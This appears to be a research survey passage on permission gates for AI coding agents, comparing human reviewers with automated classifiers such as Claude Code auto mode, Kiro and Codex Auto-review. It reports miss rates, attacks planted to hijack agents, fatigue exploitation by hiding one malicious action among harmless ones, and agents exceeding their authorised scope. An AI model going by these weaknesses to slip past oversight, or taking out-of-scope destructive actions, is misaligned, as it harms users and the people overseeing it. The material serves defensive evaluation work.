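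Four of the five systems ran without a human reviewer, and the guarantee for the fifth assumes a perfect reviewer. The intervention rates therefore don't show how much harm a person would have caught or how long the reviews would have taken. If the running example's 10,000 daily actions came in runs of 20, there would be 500 runs a day. A gate that stopped 52% of them would leave 260 unfinished, and someone would have to work out what the agent had already done in each before deciding whether it could continue.

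## Experiments on human reviewers

How much harm an approval gate prevents depends on the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches. In recent experiments where people approved or refused an agent's actions, they stopped between 14% and 76% of the harmful ones. The experiments differed in how often a request was harmful, how tired the reviewers were and what the screen showed them.

### A planted dangerous command

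Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest experiment, which produced the lowest figure. Auto mode replaces most of the coding agent's permission prompts with an automated classifier that blocks risky actions, and Anthropic wanted to know whether the classifier was safer than a person.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The table compares the testers' decisions with the classifier's verdicts on the same commands.

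| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, because the testers refused just 5.2% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked.

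These numbers are also relevant to whether a gate should block an action or ask a person to approve it. If the classifier had asked the testers about the 937 commands it blocked, and they had decided as they did in the study, they would have stopped only 137. A warning on the prompt might have raised that number.

The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They had no files of their own to lose, and they could reasonably assume that the vendor had made the environment safe. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether a few people are reliably careful or everyone is careful now and then. A deployer would need to know this to pick good reviewers.

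Anthropic was also testing a product that it was about to make the default. It doesn't report how often either side raised false alarms in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation requests don't lead to safe behavior. But Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the classifier, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about resisting attacks. His example is a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. A person who saw only that download command would have trouble recognising the danger too.

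The main limitation for an escalation policy is that the prompts were not selected for risk. The testers saw one dangerous command among routine ones, so in long sessions fewer than one command in 50 was dangerous. In the running example, one in ten escalated actions is harmful. Reviewers may read a request more carefully if they know it is fairly likely to be dangerous, in which case 13.6% is too pessimistic an estimate for a good gate.

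### How much fatigue explains

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If a review costs $2 and each harmful action causes a $1,000 loss, that decline would raise the minimum probability of harm that justifies a review from 1.2% to 4%. Fatigue may not fully explain the decline. Anthropic doesn't say that it planted the dangerous commands at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest.

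Even early in a session, testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands. Preventing fatigue would therefore have left most of the problem in place.

Simulations of tired reviewers usually start from a much better reviewer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assumes one who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, a gate that escalated 64% of them let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while a gate that escalated everything let 57% through. Turan says this result follows from the assumed decline and isn't a finding about real people.

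In the same model, an attacker can exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the gate escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones are enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success, whereas at an escalation rate of 26% the attack fails until there are about 100. But if real reviewers approve 83% of dangerous commands even before they tire, an attacker has little need to exploit fatigue.

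*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes more likely to approve with every prompt in a session. Showing the reviewer fewer prompts reduced successful attacks only when the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered, and the ranking of policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue.

### Rare targets

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images for something rare, such as a weapon in a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known result, from Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. This increase in misses is called the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners, and drivers notice fewer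 road hazards when hazards become rare.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes in the observer. They used signal detection theory, which describes a yes-or-no decision with two numbers. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well someone can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence that person wants before reporting a target. In the standard model, with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution,

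$$\text{targets caught} = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right) \qquad\qquad \text{false alarms} = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful commands and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, so $d'$ = 2.56 and $c$ = 0. If the criterion $c$ rises to 0.9 and the sensitivity $d'$ stays the same, the reviewer catches 65% of harmful commands and wrongly refuses 1.5% of safe ones.

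Caruso and colleagues found that people's criterion for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, while their sensitivity didn't change reliably. The data didn't show that professionals were less affected than novices. The sensitivity result is encouraging for approval gates because it suggests that reviewers who see few dangerous commands can still tell them from safe ones. Raising the harmful share of prompts from 0.5% to 10% should then make reviewers refuse more harmful actions, along with more safe ones.

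The true effect is probably smaller than the average. The most precise studies found the smallest shifts, a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis. A share of 10% is also still low in this research. In experiments summarised by *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers sometimes missed 40% or more of the targets when at most 10% of images contained one.

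The criterion shifted more when people learned after every image whether they had been right, but a person who approves an agent's command seldom finds out. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. The effect reversed in these experiments, and people put more borderline items into a category as it became rarer. Approving a command resembles this sorting task at least as much as it resembles searching a suitcase. If the reversal carries over, a gate that shows reviewers a higher share of dangerous commands could make them more lenient about borderline ones.

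Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared how 60 people searched when targets appeared in 10% and 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Shorter sessions might reduce mind wandering, whereas correcting a stricter criterion requires a different mix of cases or different rewards.

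### Prompts that a model selected

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing a selective gate. In this study, 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages.

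One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions run and sent the other ten for approval, including all seven that went too far. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Design | Prompts per person | Share of prompts that went too far | Such actions refused when shown | Total time |
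|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18 | 39% | 59.7% | 142 s |
| Model selects | 10 | 70% | 53.9% | 120 s |
| User sets rules | 10.9 | 52% | 33.2% | 129 s, including setup |

The model's selection nearly doubled the share of prompts that deserved a refusal, but participants didn't refuse more of them. The six-point drop between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit from selection, though it is evidence against a large one.

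Some of these actions were barely harmful. More than 80% of people in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they welcomed the help. Excluding that action, the refusal rates were 68% for the group that saw everything and 60% for the group that saw the model's selection. Harmful actions also made up 39% of what the first group saw, which is too high for a strong low-prevalence effect. An experiment that raised this share from 1% to 10% would be a fairer test of what a gate does.

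Members of the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, yet approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan interprets this as a gap between stating a preference and committing to it. Comparisons with this group are weaker than the one between the first two, because its members saw an action only if their own rule was "ask", and Yan added some members after the random assignment had ended. All three groups felt highly in control, so a deployer can't rely on reviewers' confidence instead of measuring their catch rate.

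### What the approval screen shows

Even a careful reviewer can miss a danger that the approval prompt doesn't show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and linked 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run.

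*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much better people decide when the screen shows them more information. In one scenario, which resembles the earlier certificate leak, a user wants an outside auditor to receive only the summary totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to use a permitted tool to send the auditor that file.

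Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and briefly stated their combined effect.

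| Screen | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Linked steps and stated effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them better may have helped too, but the adjusted difference between the last two screens ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two screens.

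If these rates held for the running example's 400 daily escalations, the fourth screen would stop about 30 of the 40 harmful actions, compared with 18 for the first. Reviewers would spend nearly two more hours a day and wrongly refuse about 21 more safe actions. At $2 a minute and $20 for each wrong refusal, the fourth screen would cost about $650 a day more than the first and prevent about $12,000 more harm.

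The study is small, and Hossain and colleagues call its analyses exploratory because they did not register them in advance. They also prepared correct statements of each action's effect themselves, whereas in practice software would have to produce them. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of violations, and a reviewer would get no help with the rest.

The next table applies the catch rates from all three experiments to the running example, in which the gate escalates 40 harmful actions a day and misses 10.

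| Experiment | Harmful share of prompts | Catch rate | Harmful actions carried out per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding session | One prompt per session | 13.6% | 44.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% | 32.0 |
| Yan, model selects | 70% | 53.9% | 28.4 |
| Yan, ask about every action | 39% | 59.7% | 26.1 |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked steps | 50% | 75.8% | 19.7 |

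Catch rates were much higher where harmful requests were common, as the research on rare targets would predict, but other differences between the studies could also have affected the rates. Yan's participants and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to review, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task. The harmful actions and the people also differed.

### Deference to the agent

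An agent's request for approval often includes its reasons, and people tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Expertise only partly protects against this. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when using a computer aid.

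In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial of expert deference by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Fifty specialists in causal inference used an AI coding agent to analyse a dataset and recommend a policy. The specialists had to make four technical choices, each with two defensible options. The agent made the best honest case for whichever option a coin flip selected.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In their written justifications, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The coin flip's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant, although the four favoured options together predicted 82% of the recommendations.

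In many cases the agent may have given participants an initial opinion rather than changed their minds. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, in 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched.

Neither option was wrong, so the trial doesn't show that experts would approve a harmful action. The participants were also new to the subject, and the agent had instructions to argue for one side. Still, the result is a reason to keep the agent's justification off the approval screen until the reviewer has seen what the action will do. The fourth screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues similarly takes its facts from a separate record of the agent's steps rather than the agent's own account. Herdagdelen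 and colleagues suggest that agents could argue for each option or ask for the expert's view first.

### Time costs

The running example allows one minute per review, but people in these experiments were faster. Yan's participants took about 8 seconds per prompt when they saw every action and 12 seconds when they saw only the actions the model had selected. The median decision in the study by Hossain and colleagues took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on the screen. At those speeds, 400 reviews a day would take between 53 minutes and 4.3 hours.

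Those figures cover only the decision. A developer who stops to read a request also has to pick up the interrupted work again, and the agent sits idle until the developer answers. None of the three experiments measured either delay. Anthropic reports that developers on its business plans who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which would reflect fewer interruptions and less waiting as well as less reading. But those developers chose to adopt it and may already have been more productive.

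### Raising the catch rate

The best direct evidence supports showing reviewers more about what an action will do, though it comes from only 80 volunteers. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared about whether an action can be undone, and an approval prompt could include this in a few words.

Another option is to plant known dangerous commands, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes as a way to find out whether a person's judgment is getting worse. Anthropic's experiment showed that a deployer can do this safely by changing only the text on the screen. If reviewers catch half of 100 planted commands, the deployer would know their catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

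Planted commands may also improve reviewers' attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to help people find rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also caused more false alarms. In the running example, 40 planted commands a day would raise the harmful-looking share of prompts from 10% to 18% and cost $80 in reviews. Planted commands do help with measurement, but their benefit for attention is a guess because none of these studies tested them with agent approvals.

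In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but how often a target appeared had a larger effect than its reward. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that the reviewer be someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. A developer waiting for an agent to finish a task does benefit.

Shorter shifts would help only a little if Anthropic's figures apply. With a limit of 50 prompts per person, 400 escalations would need eight reviewers, who would stop about 7 of the 40 harmful actions at a catch rate of 17%. For commands as clearly dangerous as the planted ones, automatic blocking works far better than any reviewer in that study. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Unlike the testers in the experiment, someone who runs such a system knows what depends on it and has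 a lot to lose.

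## What deployed coding agents show

Developers doing real work also approve almost every permission request from a coding agent. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them, and *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports 97.1% for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI now each offer a mode in which a model reviews most of these requests instead of the user.

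### How people use approval prompts

An approval rate of 97% is consistent with careful review. If 0.5% of actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer who sees every action approves 99.5% of them. The rate also doesn't measure how many dangerous actions users approved. To measure this, Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its study of 1,053 testers.

When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, more often than they refuse routine commands. Some of the difference is probably because they read plans more closely. But users may also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, and they rarely have a reason to refuse a routine command.

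Many users avoid the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover every Python or Node.js program, which in effect lets the agent run anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rules among a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI.

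In a one-week sample of Kiro's command-line sessions, 13.4% started with every tool trusted. Kiro prompted users for permission before 15.8% of tool calls, and they refused about 0.46% of all calls. At these rates, the running example's 10,000 daily actions would produce 1,580 prompts and 46 refusals a day.

Sessions without checks can undo much of what a gate achieves. Suppose a quarter of the running example's actions came from such sessions and were as likely to be harmful as the rest. Those sessions would execute 12.5 harmful actions a day, and the gated sessions another 7.5. The overall executed-harm rate would double from 0.10% to 0.20%, even though the gated sessions still met their bound.

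### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that applies fixed rules first and uses a model only for actions those rules don't decide. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately. Actions that match a user's narrow "allow" rules also run immediately, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any program. Edits to files inside the project run without a model check too, because version control keeps earlier versions and lets the user review the changes later.

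According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user's "deny" rules apply in every permission mode, including the one that skips other checks. By default, no mode automatically approves a recognised command to delete a critical path, although users who bypass permissions can turn off the approval prompt.

Every other action, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier. The first stage makes only a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions it allows will run, while those it flags go to a second stage, which uses the same information but reasons step by step before deciding.

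The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removed the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. But if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

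More than twenty default rules list what to block, such as mass deletions and disabled logging. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the specific action, not only something related to it. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion. A few actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, are hard denials, which the classifier is designed never to approve. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

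When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running unattended in a script, the process ends instead.

### Kiro and Codex

Kiro's "Approve for me" also applies the user's rules first, and a model reviews only the actions those rules don't cover. The model allows the action, blocks it, or asks the user if it can't decide. If it blocks something in three consecutive steps, Kiro goes back to asking the user and explains why.

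Over one week of internal use, rules handled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the other 30%. About 2% of the reviewed actions went to the user, and under 1% were blocked. That is about 60 prompts per 10,000 actions, plus any that the user's own "ask" rules trigger. The earlier sample had 1,580 per 10,000, but it covered different sessions, so the feature may not account for the whole drop. Giri and Raina don't say how many dangerous actions the model let through.

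Codex, OpenAI's agent, relies more on its sandbox. In an internal snapshot of 10,000 actions, Trębacz and colleagues counted 9,280 that stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review, a separate agent, checked the other 720 and denied seven. The main agent found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

Unlike auto mode's classifier, Codex's reviewer receives tool results and can look up missing facts. According to OpenAI's documentation, after a denial the agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

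| | Claude Code auto mode | Kiro "Approve for me" | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a model's review | Read-only tools, narrow user rules, edits inside the project | Actions the user's rules allow | Actions allowed inside the sandbox |
| Possible verdicts | Allow, block | Allow, block, ask | Allow, block |
| When a person decides | If the agent asks after a block, or after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | When the reviewer is unsure, or after 3 blocked steps in a row | If the agent asks after a denial |
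| Published statistical bound | None | None | None |

Only Kiro's reviewer can send an uncertain action straight to a person. The other two block it first. In the earlier cost example, blocking an action with a risk above 2% cost less than asking the weak reviewer about it.

### How the companies set their thresholds

Anthropic gives the most detail. It tuned the quick filter on 52 real dangerous actions to catch more of them than the reasoning stage does, and accepted that the filter would flag 8.5% of ordinary tool calls. OpenAI measured how often its reviewer approved real requests and caught synthetic dangerous ones, then judged the result conservative enough for its security teams and unobtrusive enough for its researchers. Giri and Raina say only that Kiro errs on the side of asking, and none of the three sources states a risk budget.

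Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees. Their view is compatible with using conformal methods, which only limit an average or a probability.

Anthropic may already have had a suitable sample for bounding the rate of executed harm. It used 10,000 real tool calls by its employees to measure how often auto mode wrongly blocks an action. If the sample was random, and a check of the calls auto mode allowed had also found no harm, the exact binomial bound would have put the executed-harm rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. That bound would apply only to similar work by similar users.

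### Anthropic's evidence

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the quick filter alone and for both stages together.

| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked (10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for actions like these could be between about 8% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set omits dangers that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, one user's request to clean up a proposed code change didn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history.

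The table also shows that adding the second stage lets more harmful actions through. If these rates applied to the running example, the quick filter alone would block about 846 safe actions a day and miss three of the 50 harmful ones. Adding the second stage would reduce the wrong blocks to about 40 but raise the misses to eight or nine. At $1,000 per harmful action, the second stage is worth having if each wrong block costs more than about $6.50. Anthropic says that a wrong block leads to a single retry by the agent, which may cost less than $6.50, but without the second stage, hundreds of extra blocks a day would also return many sessions to manual approval.

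A deployer could instead ask a person to review the actions on which the two stages disagree. Each day there would be about 811 of these, five of them harmful, and reviewing them would cost $1,622. The reviews would be worth the cost if the reviewer caught more than 31% of the harmful actions, but Anthropic's testers did not catch that large a share.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded any harm in these sessions from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

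This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose the mode themselves. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode to check changes to production systems by hand, as Anthropic recommends. Manual sessions may therefore contain more actions that could do serious damage.

The percentages also exclude sessions that the safety systems didn't flag. If those systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall, at 0.072% compared with 0.063%. Anthropic doesn't give the actual flagging rates.

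The safety company Apollo Research ran a more controlled test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. When Apollo tested it again, the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes attacks Anthropic had already seen. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, which are more informative, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

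Another commissioned test shows how hard it is to isolate a gate's contribution. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models resisted nearly all attacks on their own.

### When the request leaves the scope unclear

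Independent researchers found much higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to maintain software systems. Each request makes the goal clear but leaves some doubt about how far the agent may go. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far.

One reason is that 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't check. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did review. It blocked the other 29.7%, compared with 31.9% of the permitted actions, so its verdicts were no better than chance on this test.

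A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found that omissions in the requests explain much of this. It ran the AmPermBench tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and with a third agent, Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. However, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention that limit.

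Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule, such as "only files owned by alex", to each request and had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
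| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

With the added rule, the checkers missed fewer dangerous actions and blocked fewer safe ones, because the rule gave them a way to tell the two apart. Moving the threshold could not have reduced both errors, since a stricter threshold catches more dangerous actions only by blocking more safe ones.

Stronger models didn't help in the same way. With a stronger model, the checker missed 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77, and 26 of Qwen Code's 35, up from 25. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The verdicts of Claude Code's checker also vary by chance. In three runs with the same model, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

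More information about the files or jobs an action would affect helped only when the scope of the agent's permission was clear. In a common test across ten model settings, adding tool results to the original requests left the miss rate at around 60%. Stating the scope reduced misses from 58% to 9%, and adding tool results then reduced them to 2%. If an agent may delete only alex's files, for example, a checker needs to know both that limit and which files belong to alex.

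The simplest improvement may be to tell the agent what is in scope. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Claude Code also left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. But Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. Real users may not think of the relevant rule until the agent has broken it. This is an argument for having the agent ask about unclear scope once, at the start of a task, instead of having the user approve each command.

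### Judging effects instead of commands

Even when the scope is clear, the text of a command may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. A file in each project determines whether the command deletes only the old build files or the source code as well.

The Caper system runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated environment, runs the command there without network access, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

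Wu and colleagues tested Caper on SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which a careless agent causes harm, and on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Inside Claude Code, 14.8% of SABER tasks ended in harm with auto mode's classifier and 10.0% with Caper in its place. On the tasks with hidden harm, Caper lowered the rate from 62.7% to 6.9%. The comparison is fair because both systems used the same OpenAI model as the judge, but the results don't show how auto mode performs with Anthropic's own models.

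Each hidden-harm task also had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without the effects report, Caper's model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and only one of the 102 twins. When the effects were predicted from the code instead of observed, the model reduced harm about as much but still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

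If the observed rates held in the running example, Caper would stop about 42 of the 50 harmful actions and block about 100 safe ones, whereas the example's gate catches 40 harmful actions and escalates 360 safe ones. The estimate of 100 is based on only one blocked twin, so the true false-block rate could be as high as 5%, or about 500 safe actions a day. The harm in these tasks is also plainly visible as a change to a file, which may be why Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER. Agents on SABER safely completed 48.6% of tasks with Caper and 57.4% without any approval.

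A gate can let an action run before deciding whether to approve it only if the gate can undo that action. Caper can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall an email or a payment, so it cuts off the network during the trial run. YoloFS, a system in the same comparison, relies on the agent to undo its own mistakes. It had slightly more harm on SABER than no approval at all, partly because nobody can recall a password once it has been sent.

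### Why the miss rates differ

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, with Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Anthropic, tester study | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that exceeded the request | 17% |
| Yang and colleagues | 24 actions, scope mostly unstated | 54% |
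| Ji and colleagues | AmPermBench, including unchecked edits | 81% |

The rates rise as it becomes less obvious that an action is wrong. Sending a password to a stranger is almost always wrong, whatever the request, but whether it is wrong to delete a colleague's old files depends on a rule the user may never have mentioned. The tests also cover different versions of auto mode. Only the AmPermBench result counts edits that skip the classifier, so it measures the whole gate. Most of the others measure only how well the classifier judges the actions that reach it.

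A deployer therefore can't choose one of these figures as auto mode's miss rate without knowing which kinds of danger its agents produce. In the running example, a 0.1% budget allows ten of the 50 harmful actions to run without review. At a 17% miss rate, auto mode would let through eight or nine. If three of the 50 were like those in AmPermBench, with a miss rate of 81%, the expected number would exceed ten. A threshold calibrated on clear-cut dangers would also exceed the budget after a small change in the mix of dangers.

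### Fixed rules based on reversibility

A rule that requires approval for every irreversible action avoids much of this uncertainty, because a deployer can usually tell a $5 mistake from a $50,000 one without calibration data. Under the cost formula from earlier, with $2 reviews and a perfect reviewer, asking about a mistake that costs $5 to undo is worthwhile only if its probability exceeds 40%. For an action that could lose $50,000 permanently, the cut-off is 0.004%, or one in 25,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 75,000 labelled actions without harm.

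Companies that use auto mode already add such rules. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, deny recursive deletions outright. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. OpenAI advises developers to adjust the sandbox and write narrow rules first, rather than have the reviewer approve a stream of routine requests.

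Reversibility works less well when a model weighs it among many other considerations. In one test by Yang and colleagues, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them. For 15 of those, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small, but a reversible action may still be one the user never permitted.

Fixed rules also have costs, and the first is that simple ones are coarse. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AJAR*, asked several gates about calls that a task didn't need, such as a payment to the wrong account. They weighted each unneeded call by reversibility and reach: 1 if it was reversible and affected only the user, 3 if it was reversible but affected others, 9 if it was irreversible and affected only the user, and 27 if it was irreversible and affected others or moved money. A gate's score is the share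 of that total weight it would allow:

$$\text{excess privilege} = \frac{\sum_{c} w(c)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{gate allows } c]}{\sum_{c} w(c)}$$

A rule that allowed only the tools each task needed, with any inputs, left 36% open, because the right payment and the wrong one use the same tool. Auto mode left 30% open, which was little better. A rule that also fixed the exact inputs left 0.2% open, but Sharma and colleagues wrote it from the answer key, and it still blocked about 9% of the calls that a typical task required.

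Tighter gates often reduced task completion. Agents completed 89.0% of tasks with auto mode, compared with 92.4% without it, and one access-control system that left only 11% open reduced completion from 85.6% to 50.5%. But Progent, which has a model write a list of permitted tools and inputs for each task, left 10% open without reducing the number of completed tasks. The scores for how much a gate leaves open describe what it would allow if asked, not how often agents propose such calls. Auto mode's score covers only the calls that the agent issued when told to.

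Deciding what counts as reversible is also difficult. Auto mode treats edits inside a project as safe because version control can restore earlier versions, but it can't restore work that nobody committed. In AmPermBench's clean-up tasks, where agents often edited files directly and so came under this exemption, auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions that went too far.

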